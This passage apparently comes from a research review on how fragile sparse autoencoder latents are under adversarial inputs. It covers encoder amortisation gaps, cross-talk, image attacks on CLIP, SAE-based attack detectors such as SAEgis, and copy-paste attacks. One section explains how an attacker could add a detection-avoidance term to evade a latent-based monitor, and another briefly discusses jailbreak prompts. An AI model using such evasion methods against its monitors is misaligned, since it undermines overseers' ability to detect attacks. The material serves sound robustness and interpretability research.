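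## Does the fragility come from the encoder or from the model?

A changed token affects a latent in two steps. The model turns the text into an activation h, and the encoder turns h into latent values. Li and colleagues showed that changing one token can replace most of a text's top latents, but either step could be responsible. The change might move h so far that any method of reading it would give a new result, or h might barely move and the encoder might amplify the difference.

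| Observation | If the encoder is mainly at fault | If the model is mainly at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that h moves | Much smaller than the distance between unrelated texts | Comparable to that distance |
| Linear probes on h | Give the same results | Often give different results |
| A slower search for the best code, with the same dictionary | Finds nearly the original latents | Finds changed latents |
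| Later layers of the model | Work as before | Respond to the change |

The evidence so far is mixed. Probes on the attacked activations rarely changed, which suggests the fragility comes from the encoder. But one latent fell from 5th to 53,728th place, which is hard to explain unless the activation moved a long way. The movement of the activation and the encoder's sensitivity to it multiply. If an edit moves the activation h by 2 units and the encoder changes the code by 3 units for each unit of movement, the code changes by 6, and halving either effect would halve the total.

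### Why a one-pass encoder must sometimes be wrong

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the usual kind of encoder, one linear map followed by one nonlinear function, cannot always find the right code, even when a slower search could. Their theorem concerns N features, at most K of them active at once, compressed into M dimensions. It assumes that K is at least 2, that M is smaller than N but at least about K log(N/K), and that the compression roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes (the restricted isometry property). Under these conditions, compressed sensing theory guarantees that a search can recover the features from the compressed vector, apart from their signs. They proved that the encoder must still have an amortisation gap above zero.

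The proof looks at the encoder's raw values, before the nonlinear function:

1. Take the N inputs that each contain a single feature. When only feature 2 is present, latent 1 should be off, so its raw value must be zero or negative.
2. Features 1 and 2 can also appear together, because K is at least 2. Latent 1 should then equal the amount of feature 1. Its raw value is linear, so it is the sum of what the two features contribute separately, and this sum is correct only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero.
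3. The same holds for every pair, so each raw value must respond to its own feature and to no other. In a table of the N raw values for the N inputs, every entry off the diagonal is zero, which makes all N rows independent.
4. The encoder computes all these values from a vector with only M entries, so at most M rows can be independent. Since M is smaller than N, no such encoder exists.

The earlier example with three features in two dimensions has the same conflict. Latent 1's linear reading would have to be zero on both v2 and v3. These two directions span the plane, so the reading would be zero everywhere, including on v1. The example illustrates only the algebra. It does not meet the theorem's other conditions, because a mixture of v1 and v3 can produce the same activation as v2. The proof uses ReLU, but its second step also works for JumpReLU and TopK, which leave an active latent's raw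 value unchanged.

This is a worst-case result about exact recovery. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it does not contradict earlier proofs that simple autoencoders can recover sparse codes, because those proofs assume randomly drawn codes and allow a small chance of failure. The theorem is relevant to attacks because an attacker looks for the worst case, but it does not show how large the errors are or whether the inputs that cause them are close to ordinary text.

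An encoder can be inaccurate without being unstable. An encoder whose outputs were always half the correct values would have an amortisation gap, but a small change in h would change its outputs only slightly. The encoder's error can explain the attacks only if it changes sharply between two similar activations.

### How large is the gap in practice?

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. The formula gives 3 × ln(16/3), or about 5, which is less than the 8 dimensions available, so a search should be able to recover the codes. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true features and averaging the correlations.

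| Information available | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | An encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than a standard encoder |
| The true dictionary | Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than a standard one, and optimising each code separately scored highest |
| Neither | Standard encoders, encoders with a hidden layer and optimisation on the autoencoder's own dictionary scored about the same. Sparse coding, which optimises the codes during training too, scored over 10 per cent higher |

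In a larger version of the first test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the gap was slightly wider.

The last row is closest to real use, where nobody knows the true dictionary. Better inference barely helped there because the dictionary was poor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a similar result with FISTA, a standard algorithm for sparse inference. Running FISTA on an autoencoder's frozen dictionary worked less well than using FISTA while learning a new dictionary. A weak encoder may therefore cause errors both by inferring the wrong features from activations and by making training produce a worse dictionary.

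O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,896 latents. They had GPT-4o write labels for 500 latents from each dictionary and then use the labels to predict where the latents fire. The median F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder and 0.83 for one whose encoder had a hidden layer. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which they attribute to poor tuning. The latents from the more complex encoder were easier to label, but each method learned its own dictionary, so the encoder may not explain all of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether these latents were also harder to manipulate.

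*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) summarises other experiments that kept a trained dictionary and improved only the inference. Sun and colleagues (2026) refined the codes with ISTA, a simpler relative of FISTA. This improved reconstruction, but probes trained on the latents of one common design did about as well as before. On the small model Pythia-160M, however, more thorough inference made interventions on latents more selective. These results fit the finding by Engels and colleagues that a slower search removes only 3 to 5 per cent of the unexplained variance. The encoder's share of the error therefore seems small on ordinary text. It could be larger on attacked text, because an attacker selects inputs on which the encoder does badly.

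### Cross-talk between latents

The theorem shows that errors must exist, but not what causes them on a particular input. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derived an identity that separates the causes. An active latent has the value z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where w_i is its row of encoder weights and b_i its bias. The activation is the reconstruction plus the error r, so h = Σ z_j d_j + r, where d_j is latent j's direction in the dictionary. (This version leaves out the decoder's bias.) Substituting the second equation into the first gives

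0 = (w_i · d_i − 1) z_i + Σ (w_i · d_j) z_j + b_i + w_i · r, where the sum runs over every j other than i.

The four terms have the following meanings:

- (w_i · d_i − 1) z_i is the self-response mismatch. It is zero if the encoder's raw value rises by exactly one unit for each unit of the latent's own direction.
- Σ (w_i · d_j) z_j is the incoming cross-talk, the amount that other active latents' directions add to latent i.
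- b_i is the bias. It can cancel the average cross-talk, but it is the same for every input, so it cannot cancel the cross-talk on each one.
- w_i · r is the residual coupling, the part of the reconstruction error that affects latent i.

In the three-feature example, the activation v2 + 0.1 v1 gives latents 1 and 2 the values 0.70 and 1.06. The encoder uses the feature directions themselves as weights and has no bias, so the mismatch and bias terms for latent 1 are zero. Its cross-talk is 0.6 × 1.06 = 0.636, and its residual coupling is −0.636. Nearly all of latent 1's value is cross-talk, and the reconstruction overshoots the activation by 0.636 along v1.

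The identity is algebraic, so it holds on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. A researcher could compute its terms before and after an attack. A jump in cross-talk would mean that other latents' directions are raising this latent's activation, while a jump in residual coupling would mean that the latent is responding to something the dictionary cannot represent. Costa and Tolooshams instead used the identity to study how an autoencoder's design affects the overlap between its latents.

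They trained four kinds of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active at a time. When the encoder had to use the same directions as the decoder, with no bias, training pushed the directions of latents that often fire together towards right angles. When the encoder could learn its own weights, the dictionary directions of such latents overlapped more, but w_i · d_j stayed close to zero for these pairs because the learned weights cancelled much of the overlap. The angles between dictionary directions are therefore not enough to tell us how vulnerable a latent is. My three-feature example, which uses the same directions for the encoder and decoder, overstates the cross-talk in a typical trained encoder.

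This protection depends on the training data, though. Training reduces cross-talk between latents that fire together often and strongly, but there is little pressure to reduce it between latents that almost never do. An attack can activate combinations of latents that were rare in training, so cross-talk between them may remain. Costa and Tolooshams did not test attacks, but they warn that their approximation, which treats the encoder's codes as close to optimal, may become less accurate on inputs unlike the training data.

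The encoder also cannot remove all the cross-talk, for the same reason as in the theorem. Suppose every latent responds to its own direction with a gain of exactly 1. With N latents in M dimensions, the root mean square of the other gains, w_i · d_j, must then be at least √((N − M) / (M(N − 1))). The GPT-2 dictionaries have 16,896 latents in 768 dimensions, so the minimum is about 0.035. Cross-talk of that size is harmless between a single pair of latents, but an attacker can add it up over many pairs.

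### How small overlaps add up in the model

Small changes to the model's own features can add up in the same way. Suppose that 100 features each have a cosine of 0.05 with the direction of feature j. Raising each of them by 0.1 shifts the reading of feature j by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though its true amount has not changed. If the 100 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.05.

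The activation does move in this example. If the 100 directions are at right angles, h moves a total distance of 1, half of it along feature j's direction. The change is small only when each feature is considered separately.

This makes it difficult to tell which step is at fault. An encoder that outputs 0.5 units of feature j is wrong about the features present. But the model's next layer also multiplies h by fixed weights, so it could make the same error. If it does, the latent correctly indicates what the model will use, even though the latent and the model are both wrong about the text. If it doesn't, only the latent is wrong.

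Gorton and Lewis argue that this kind of interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and that it can accumulate because each layer passes its errors to the next. In their toy networks, the average interference between pairs of features was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs. They also studied versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. Autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because they could think of no other change that would make reconstruction easier. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also found a lower reconstruction error for the robust model,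 but only by 2.65 per cent.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They used an autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses, based on how evenly the total activation is spread over the latents. If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, this number should fall. It fell by up to 60 per cent in networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled in networks that had to distinguish two. Larger networks were also more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images in ten classes, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold.

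Both results could be right, because Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, a much harder task, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks make a reduction more likely. But a network that becomes more robust while using more features is a problem for the claim that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. Both groups also used autoencoders to measure superposition, so changes in how well the autoencoder fits the activations could affect their results.

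### Do attacks follow the overlaps?

Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly, by predicting what an attack should look like. Their synthetic network receives several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, compresses them into m dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. Because the network is linear, they could work out which small change to the input most favours class b over class a:

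δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_b − w_a),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Each input changes in proportion to how its direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. Evidence for an unrelated class therefore changes too if that class shares dimensions with the other two.

A standard gradient attack, which has no access to this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. In another test, one class's direction was kept at right angles to all the others, and attacks between other classes did not change that class's inputs.

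The theory also predicts when an attack made for one network will work on another. Two networks with the same angles between their class directions have the same best attacks, even if one set of directions is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data to control how similar these angles were across networks. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred.

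The pattern was weaker in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues measured the correlation between how much the class directions overlap and how pixel attacks affect each class, excluding the original and target classes. The correlation was 0.89 when ten classes were squeezed into 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 with 10 dimensions. In networks without a built-in bottleneck, it rose when stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation, made them use fewer dimensions.

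This is good evidence that attacks can exploit overlaps within a model, but it only concerns the classes that a network outputs. Stevinson and colleagues could read the class directions from the final layer's weights, but latents describe intermediate layers, whose features nobody knows in advance. A similar test for latents would use the overlaps between a latent's encoder weights and the model's features to predict which tokens activate it, then compare them with the tokens that a search finds.

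### Exact sparse codes can be unstable too

Even the best sparse code can change a lot when the activation moves slightly, so replacing the one-pass encoder with sparse inference would not remove all the fragility.

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, worked out conditions under which it does not. They studied codes that minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

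where D is the dictionary, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small, sparse codes. Their data were images, but the mathematics is the same for an activation h. At the minimum, every active direction has an overlap with the leftover, h − Dz, of exactly λ in size. Inactive directions have an overlap of at most λ, and the closer they are to λ, the closer they are to becoming active. The encoder gap τ_s is the largest margin by which all but s of the directions fall short of λ. If an attacker moves h by at most ν, and τ_s is greater than 2ν, then the code moves by at most

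ν / √(1 − η_s).

The constant η_s measures how far any s directions in the dictionary can be from being at right angles to each other. If η_s is 0, the code moves no further than the activation does, and if it is 0.75, the code can move up to twice as far. As η_s approaches 1, the bound becomes useless.

This guarantee never covers movements larger than λ/2, because the gap τ_s cannot exceed λ. Raising λ raises this limit but makes the code less accurate. Choosing a larger s widens the gap but also raises η_s, because larger groups of directions are more likely to overlap badly. The guarantee also bounds only the distance the code moves, so weak latents can still switch on or off within that bound.

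Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, report how badly a learned dictionary can fail these conditions. They encoded handwritten digits and ran the search until the codes were almost exactly optimal. Relative to the size of the pixel change, slightly warping a digit changed its code the most, moving it towards a different image changed it less, and random noise changed it the least.

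The explanation again involves overlap. Suppose two active directions have an overlap of ρ, and the input moves along the difference between them. One latent rises and the other falls by the same amount, and the code moves 1/√(1 − ρ) times as far as the input. This ratio, the gain, is about 1.6 when the overlap is 0.6. The gain can be much larger when many directions are active, because a combination of them can nearly cancel even if no two are close to parallel. For one digit with 122 active directions, the largest overlap between any two was about 0.6, but the maximum gain was 6.33. A single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to produce the same gain.

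Accuracy and stability can therefore conflict. To distinguish two nearly parallel directions, any method must magnify the small difference between them, which also magnifies any disturbance along that difference. One-pass encoders face the same trade-off. If two dictionary directions overlap by 0.95, an encoder row that responds fully to one and ignores the other must have a length of at least 3.2, so moving h in the worst direction changes the latent by at least 3.2 times the distance moved.

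The digit dictionary was not built for a language model, and far more of its directions were active at once than the few dozen typical of sparse autoencoders. Near-cancellation should be less likely with fewer active directions. The maximum gain for any given text is easy to compute as one divided by the smallest singular value of the dictionary's active columns, which measures how close those columns come to cancelling.

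### Experiments that could separate the causes

The simplest experiment is to measure how far h moves in a successful attack, which linear probes cannot show. Researchers would need to compare that distance with how far h moves after a synonym swap or a random token insertion, and with the distance between the values of h for unrelated texts. They could also restrict the search to tokens that move h by less than a set amount, then tighten the limit until the attack fails. If attacks still worked when h moved no further than it does for a synonym, the encoder would be the most likely source of the fragility.

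Another version skips the model and perturbs h directly to find the smallest change that replaces half of the top latents. This would measure the encoder's fragility by itself. An attacker who can only change tokens may be unable to produce that change in h, so comparing the two results would show how much protection the model provides.

A second experiment would keep the attacked texts and the dictionary but replace the encoder with sparse inference. If sparse inference found nearly the same latents before and after the attack, the fragility would come from the encoder. If the latents changed, the cause could be a change in the model's features, a poor dictionary, or instability in the best code itself. Computing the maximum gain for each text would help test for that instability.

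A favourable result would also need a further check, because the attacker chose each token to fool one particular encoder, and almost any replacement might resist those tokens. The researchers would have to run a new attack against the sparse inference, which would be slow because every candidate token requires a new search for the best code.

A test that takes less computation can show whether the encoder's code is the best available for the latents it has chosen. At the best fit, the reconstruction error r is at right angles to the direction d_i of every active latent, so d_i · r is zero. Costa and Tolooshams tracked this quantity during training and found that it shrank but did not reach zero. In the three-feature example it is −0.636 for latent 1, which correctly indicates that a better code exists. If it were much further from zero on attacked texts than on ordinary ones, the encoder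 would be making more avoidable errors on the attacked texts. The test can't detect whether the encoder has chosen the wrong set of latents.

Neither experiment can show whether the model's own features changed, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. A third experiment would therefore use a small network with known features, train an autoencoder on its activations, and attack the latents by changing the network's input. For each attack, researchers could compare the changes in the true feature amounts, the best sparse code and the encoder's output. In the three-feature example, moving from v2 to v2 + 0.1 v1 changes the true amounts by a distance of 0.1 and the encoder's output by about 0.7, so most of the change in the output comes from the encoder.

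The components of this experiment already exist. Stevinson and colleagues attacked networks with known features, and O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders with sparse inference on synthetic data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* comes closest to replacing the encoder, but it used a frozen dictionary to compare how well the codes recovered known features and did not test them under attack. Someone may have replaced the encoder on attacked language-model inputs, but no such result is widely known. A synthetic version would require few resources, but its results would carry over to language models only if the artificial features overlapped and occurred together in realistic ways.

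## What do adversarial images look like in sparse features?

In the language experiments, the attacker tried to change the latents, and researchers checked whether the model still represented the text correctly. In most work on images, the attacker instead tries to change the model's answer, and researchers observe what happens to the latents. The latents should change, because the model processes the attacked image differently. The open questions are how much of the attack appears in the latents and whether someone could use them to detect it.

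### An exploratory study of CLIP

In an appendix to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson and colleagues examined CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP processes pictures with a 12-layer vision transformer, which divides each picture into square patches. It keeps a vector for each patch, plus a "class token" vector that gathers information about the whole picture. The researchers used public autoencoders with 49,152 latents for 768-dimensional activations. Some took the class token as input, and others took the average of the patch vectors.

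They produced 10,000 adversarial images that CLIP misclassified, changing no pixel value by more than 0.02, and paired each with its original. As a control, they tested images with random noise. They then inserted an autoencoder at one layer, so that the next layer received the reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h, and measured how often CLIP still classified the images correctly.

| Pictures | No autoencoder (% correct) | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
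|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Random noise | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 85 |
| Attacked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Most of the attack seems to pass through the latents. Inserting the autoencoder restored almost none of the correct answers at layers 2, 5 and 8, and 11 per cent at layer 11. It would have restored most of them if the attack had worked mainly through the reconstruction error.

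The results from the early layers are weaker evidence than they look, because Stevinson and colleagues do not specify whether they replaced the class token, the patches or both. If they replaced only the class token at layer 2, the attack could still have affected CLIP's answer through the patches. The layer 11 result is more informative, because by then the answer depends mostly on the class token. The autoencoder clearly affected the answer there, since accuracy on the original pictures fell by 14 points, but CLIP still misclassified 89 per cent of the attacked pictures.

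Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder might filter out some of the adversarial change, which would explain the 11 per cent. A simpler possibility is that some attacked pictures lie only just inside the wrong class, where any disturbance could push them back, and the reconstruction at layer 11 was a large disturbance. A random change of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations, but they do not report testing one.

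They also compared the latents of original, attacked and noisy images layer by layer. They plotted the number of active latents, the number shared by the original and its altered version, the Jaccard index of the two sets, and the average strength of the active latents. They made these plots with two cutoffs for counting a latent as active, 0.1 and 0.001. They describe the work as a preliminary feasibility test and draw no conclusions from the plots about how attacks change these measures.

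The design is still useful for a fuller study. The noise control can show whether an attack disturbs the latents more than a harmless pixel change. The two cutoffs matter because, in language models, ordinary edits mostly switch off latents close to the threshold. If an attack lowered the overlap at 0.001 but not at 0.1, it would probably be affecting mostly weak latents, as those edits do. A drop at both cutoffs would mean that the attack also replaces strong latents.

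### Turning the traces into a detector

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Its developers trained autoencoders at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, using 500,000 samples. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, 64 of which are active at a time. The autoencoders were trained only to reconstruct activations, without any information about attacks.

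The detector then needs a small set of attacked pictures, from which it picks out the relevant latents:

1. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model with the prompt "Describe this image."
2. Score each latent on each picture as its peak value times log(1 + n), where n is the number of image tokens (roughly, regions of the picture) on which it fires.
3. Subtract the latent's average score on clean pictures from its average on attacked ones, and keep the 256 latents with the largest differences.
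4. For a new picture, count how many of these 256 latents fire on each image token, and average the counts.
5. Flag the picture if its average is above a threshold that only 2 per cent of a separate set of clean pictures exceed.

The logarithm in the score stops widespread but weak latents from dominating. A latent that peaks at 3 and fires on 20 tokens scores 3 × ln 21, or about 9.1, while one that peaks at 6 and fires on only two tokens still scores 6 × ln 3, or about 6.6.

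The developers tested three attacks: SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. All three alter a picture to fool other models and rely on the change also fooling the target. The pictures came from two collections of everyday images, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one of medical images. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures, so a difference of one percentage point in the share of attacks caught is one picture.

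The developers compared SAEgis with two other detectors. The "dense" detector compares a picture's ordinary activations with the average activations for clean and for attacked pictures. PIP, an older method, trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pictures that were attacked, and recall is the share of attacked pictures that the detector flags.

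| Detector | Familiar pictures and attack: precision / recall (%) | New kind of picture: precision / recall (%) | New attack: change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 85.3 | −46.6 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 / 97.0 | 93.1 / 96.2 | −1.0 |
| Dense, one layer | 98.3 / 88.4 | 67.8 / 92.5 | −43.3 |
| Dense, three layers | 97.6 / 98.6 | 71.4 / 99.9 | −1.5 |
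| PIP | 97.8 / 92.4 | 96.8 / 70.4 | −7.5 |

On familiar pictures and attacks, the latents offer no advantage over ordinary activations, and the three-layer dense detector does slightly better than SAEgis. SAEgis does clearly better only on a new kind of picture. After tuning on medical images, the three-layer dense detector wrongly flagged about 95 of 100 clean LLaVA pictures as attacks in the M-Attack test, while SAEgis flagged about 10. But the dense detector only compares averages, so a linear probe trained on the activations would have been a stronger baseline, and the developers did not include one.

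The detector relies on many weak signals rather than a single "attack latent", since its recall became stable only with at least 128 latents. The size of the reconstruction error was almost useless for detection because it hardly differed between clean and attacked pictures. This fits the evidence from CLIP that attacks pass mostly through the latents, although ordinary variation between pictures could also hide a small change in the error, as it can for text.

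### Where detection gets worse

Some results were much worse than the averages. When the developers chose the latents using medical images and tested them on NIPS17, the three-layer version's precision against FOA-Attack fell to 81.9 per cent. With 100 clean pictures in the test, that means about 22 false alarms, when the threshold was meant to allow two. The false alarms rose because the clean NIPS17 pictures activated more of the chosen latents than the clean medical images did. In another case the shift went the other way, so the threshold was too high and let attacked pictures through.

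Recalibrating the threshold on clean pictures from the new source might fix both problems, but it would not help with some new attacks. When the developers chose latents using SSA-CWA, read them at the layer that passes visual information to the language model, and tested on the other two attacks, recall ranged from 28 to 58 per cent. On NIPS17, the counts for clean and attacked pictures overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated them well.

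In the first block of the vision encoder, recall on the new attacks stayed between 83 and 98 per cent, and the three attacks shared many of their chosen latents. Deeper in the model, SSA-CWA shared fewer latents with the other two, while M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which have similar designs, still shared most of theirs. The developers think early latents respond to fine textures that all three attacks leave in the pixels, while later ones respond to broader shifts that depend on the attack.

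*Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* seems to contradict this. It reports that attacks on CLIP-based models changed linear probes for simple concepts, such as colour, only in later layers. Both findings can be true, because an attack can add a fine texture that some early latents detect without making the early layers represent a red object as less red. The paper also points out that disagreement between early and late probes could reveal an attack.

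Two choices make the SAEgis results somewhat optimistic. The developers chose their three layers and the number of latents by testing FOA-Attack on images from the medical collection, using latents selected on NIPS17, and their main results include this same combination. They also set each threshold on only 100 clean images, so it depends on the two or three highest counts.

False alarms would matter more in practice than the precision figures suggest, because half of the test pictures were attacked. If only one picture in 1,000 were attacked, and the detector caught 97 per cent of attacks and flagged 2 per cent of clean pictures, fewer than one in 20 flagged pictures would be an attack.

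### Attacked, wrong or just unusual?

SAEgis counts every deliberately altered picture as an attack, whether or not the model gives a wrong answer. Its developers do not report how it responds to random noise, blur or heavy compression. Its most transferable latents seem to respond to fine texture, so these harmless changes might also set it off. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found that latents can also detect pictures unlike a model's training data, so some "attack" latents may respond to unusual pictures in general.

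Naturally difficult photographs would make a good test of SAEgis. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) describes ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, although people recognise about 90 per cent of them. If SAEgis flagged many of these, it would be detecting difficulty as well as tampering. Pictures with a misleading word written on them would be another useful test. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to counter this kind of attack.

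Disturbed latents are also an unreliable sign that the model will make a mistake. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a classifier on heavily blurred pictures, which raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent. They trained autoencoders on the original and fine-tuned classifiers and compared the codes for sharp and blurred versions of the same pictures. The similarity between the two codes was distributed almost identically in both classifiers. The fine-tuned model coped better with blur even though blur disturbed its latents about as much as before. However, they compared the codes for image patches, while the model classifies from the class token, so they could have missed an improvement there.

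Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, found a closer link between disturbance and error using a different kind of autoencoder. It has units that learn from labelled examples to represent chosen concepts, such as "beard", and to locate them in the picture. Each of these units gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether its concept is present. The researchers attacked pictures with a single gradient step and measured the entropy of the scores, which is higher when the scores are more ambiguous.

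On photographs of faces, the average entropy at one layer of a vision transformer rose from 0.223 to 0.379 after the attack. Ordinary pictures that the model got wrong also had higher entropy at almost every layer tested, but the increase was much smaller (to 0.246 at the same layer). A threshold on the entropy separated attacked from clean pictures well. The chance that an attacked picture had higher entropy than a clean one was between 0.87 and 0.97, depending on the model and dataset.

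The direction of the change, however, depended on the dataset. At the transformer's first layer, attacks raised the entropy for faces from 0.249 to 0.320 but lowered it for general ImageNet photographs from 0.225 to 0.171. Ding and colleagues interpret the lower values as false confidence in a few concepts. A detector that flags high entropy at that layer would therefore work on the faces but fail on the ImageNet photographs.

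They also measured how far an attack shifted the concept scores at each layer, then retrained one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. Retraining layers with larger shifts generally improved accuracy on attacked pictures more. For faces, retraining the transformer layer with the largest shift raised accuracy from 70 to 87 per cent, while retraining the layer with the smallest shift raised it to 74 per cent. This suggests the concept scores partly reflect where the model is vulnerable, not just instability in the autoencoder.

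### Why fragile latents can still reveal an attack

Latents work well for detecting adversarial images because small changes to an input can rewrite them. An attacker who cares only about the model's answer has no reason to keep the latents normal, so the attack disturbs many of them as a side effect. Stevinson and colleagues, who theorise that attacks exploit overlaps between features, expect such attacks to activate features in combinations that natural images do not produce. A detector can learn to recognise some of those combinations.

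An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid them. In place of minimising only A(x′), the loss that makes the model give the wrong answer for a picture x′, the attacker could minimise

A(x′) + γ P(x′),

where P is the total amount by which the detector's 256 latents exceed their cutoff for firing, and γ sets how much weight to give to staying hidden. The count that SAEgis uses has no useful gradient, but P does, and pixels can change by tiny amounts. The attacker would not even need to silence all 256 latents, because clean pictures activate some of them too. Getting the average count below the threshold would be enough.

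The CLIP experiment suggests a limit on this strategy. If an attack has to work through the latents, the attacker cannot keep all of them unchanged. But SAEgis counts fewer than 1 per cent of the latents at each layer, so the attacker can still change the rest. In the extreme case, a picture of a cat that the model takes for a dog could produce the same latents as a real picture of a dog, and no detector that reads only those latents could tell the two pictures apart.

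Neither SAEgis nor the work by Ding and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection. Their results show that latents can catch existing attacks, but not that a detector based on latents is secure. *SpaNN* (2025) includes such a test, though its detector uses no autoencoder and targets adversarial patches (small conspicuous areas added to a picture). It gave the attacker access to the detection method and added a term for avoiding detection to the attack's loss. The resulting patches were less effective as attacks. They also got past several rival detectors that the attacker had not optimised against, two of which had detection rates well below those reported in their original papers.

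A similar test of SAEgis would need to count the attacks that both evade the detector and change the model's answer, since an attack that evades detection but no longer works is harmless. The outcome would also depend on what the attacker can access. The attacks in the SAEgis experiments never used the target model's weights, and an attacker using the same methods could not compute P without the autoencoder or a good substitute. The developers plan to publish their autoencoders, so an attacker would have the autoencoder behind any detector that used those exact copies. A privately trained autoencoder might be harder to evade, since autoencoders trained separately often learn different latents.

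### How this compares with language models

Attacks that target a language model's output also leave traces in its sparse features. Saiyed and colleagues compared the active latents on random inputs with those on jailbreak prompts that two automated methods found. Across three language models, the average Jaccard index between the sets of active latents was 0.36 for two jailbreak prompts and 0.09 for a jailbreak prompt and a random input. Part of this gap may come from differences in subject and format between the jailbreak prompts and the random inputs, and Mei and Ma found that format can have a large effect by itself.

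The attacks by Li and colleagues were designed to change the latents, not to keep them looking normal. The untargeted attacks often left the latents in an unusual state, so a detector for unusual latents might catch them more easily than it would catch an ordinary jailbreak. The attacks' high success rates therefore do not show how easily an attacker could evade a detector like SAEgis. To do that, the attacker would have to keep hundreds of latents within their usual range while still changing the model's answer.

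The image results also provide little evidence about how reliable a latent's label is. When an attack makes a model mistake a cat for a dog, a "dog" latent that fires may correctly reflect what the model represents, even though the picture shows a cat. To show that the latent itself is at fault, researchers would need to change the latents of an image model while keeping its answer and internal representation the same. No one appears to have published such a test. Images suit it well because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker about 150,000 numbers to adjust by tiny amounts, whereas the attacks on language models had to replace or add a whole token.

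## Can interpretable features be used to design adversarial inputs?

An accurate account of a network's features should help people predict which inputs will fool it. Checking those predictions tests an interpretation without relying on how plausible its labels sound. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, using what they had found inside the network to choose objects or words to paste into pictures. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders have mostly run a related test, editing the activations instead of the input.

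### Copy-paste attacks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what the layers of an image classifier represent. They collected about a million activations, arranged them in two dimensions so that similar ones were close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they generated a synthetic image to represent its average activation. To compare two classes, they sorted these images by how much more strongly each supported one class than the other.

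In a comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one detector seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. A larger baseball changed the classification to "baseball". The network also seemed to distinguish woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles, probably because more of the woks in its training pictures contained them.

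Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. A pasted object might work simply by covering the original, so they also compared each patch with a square of random noise. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports a success rate of 45 per cent for the noodles and up to 93 per cent for patches that exploit detectors with two roles.

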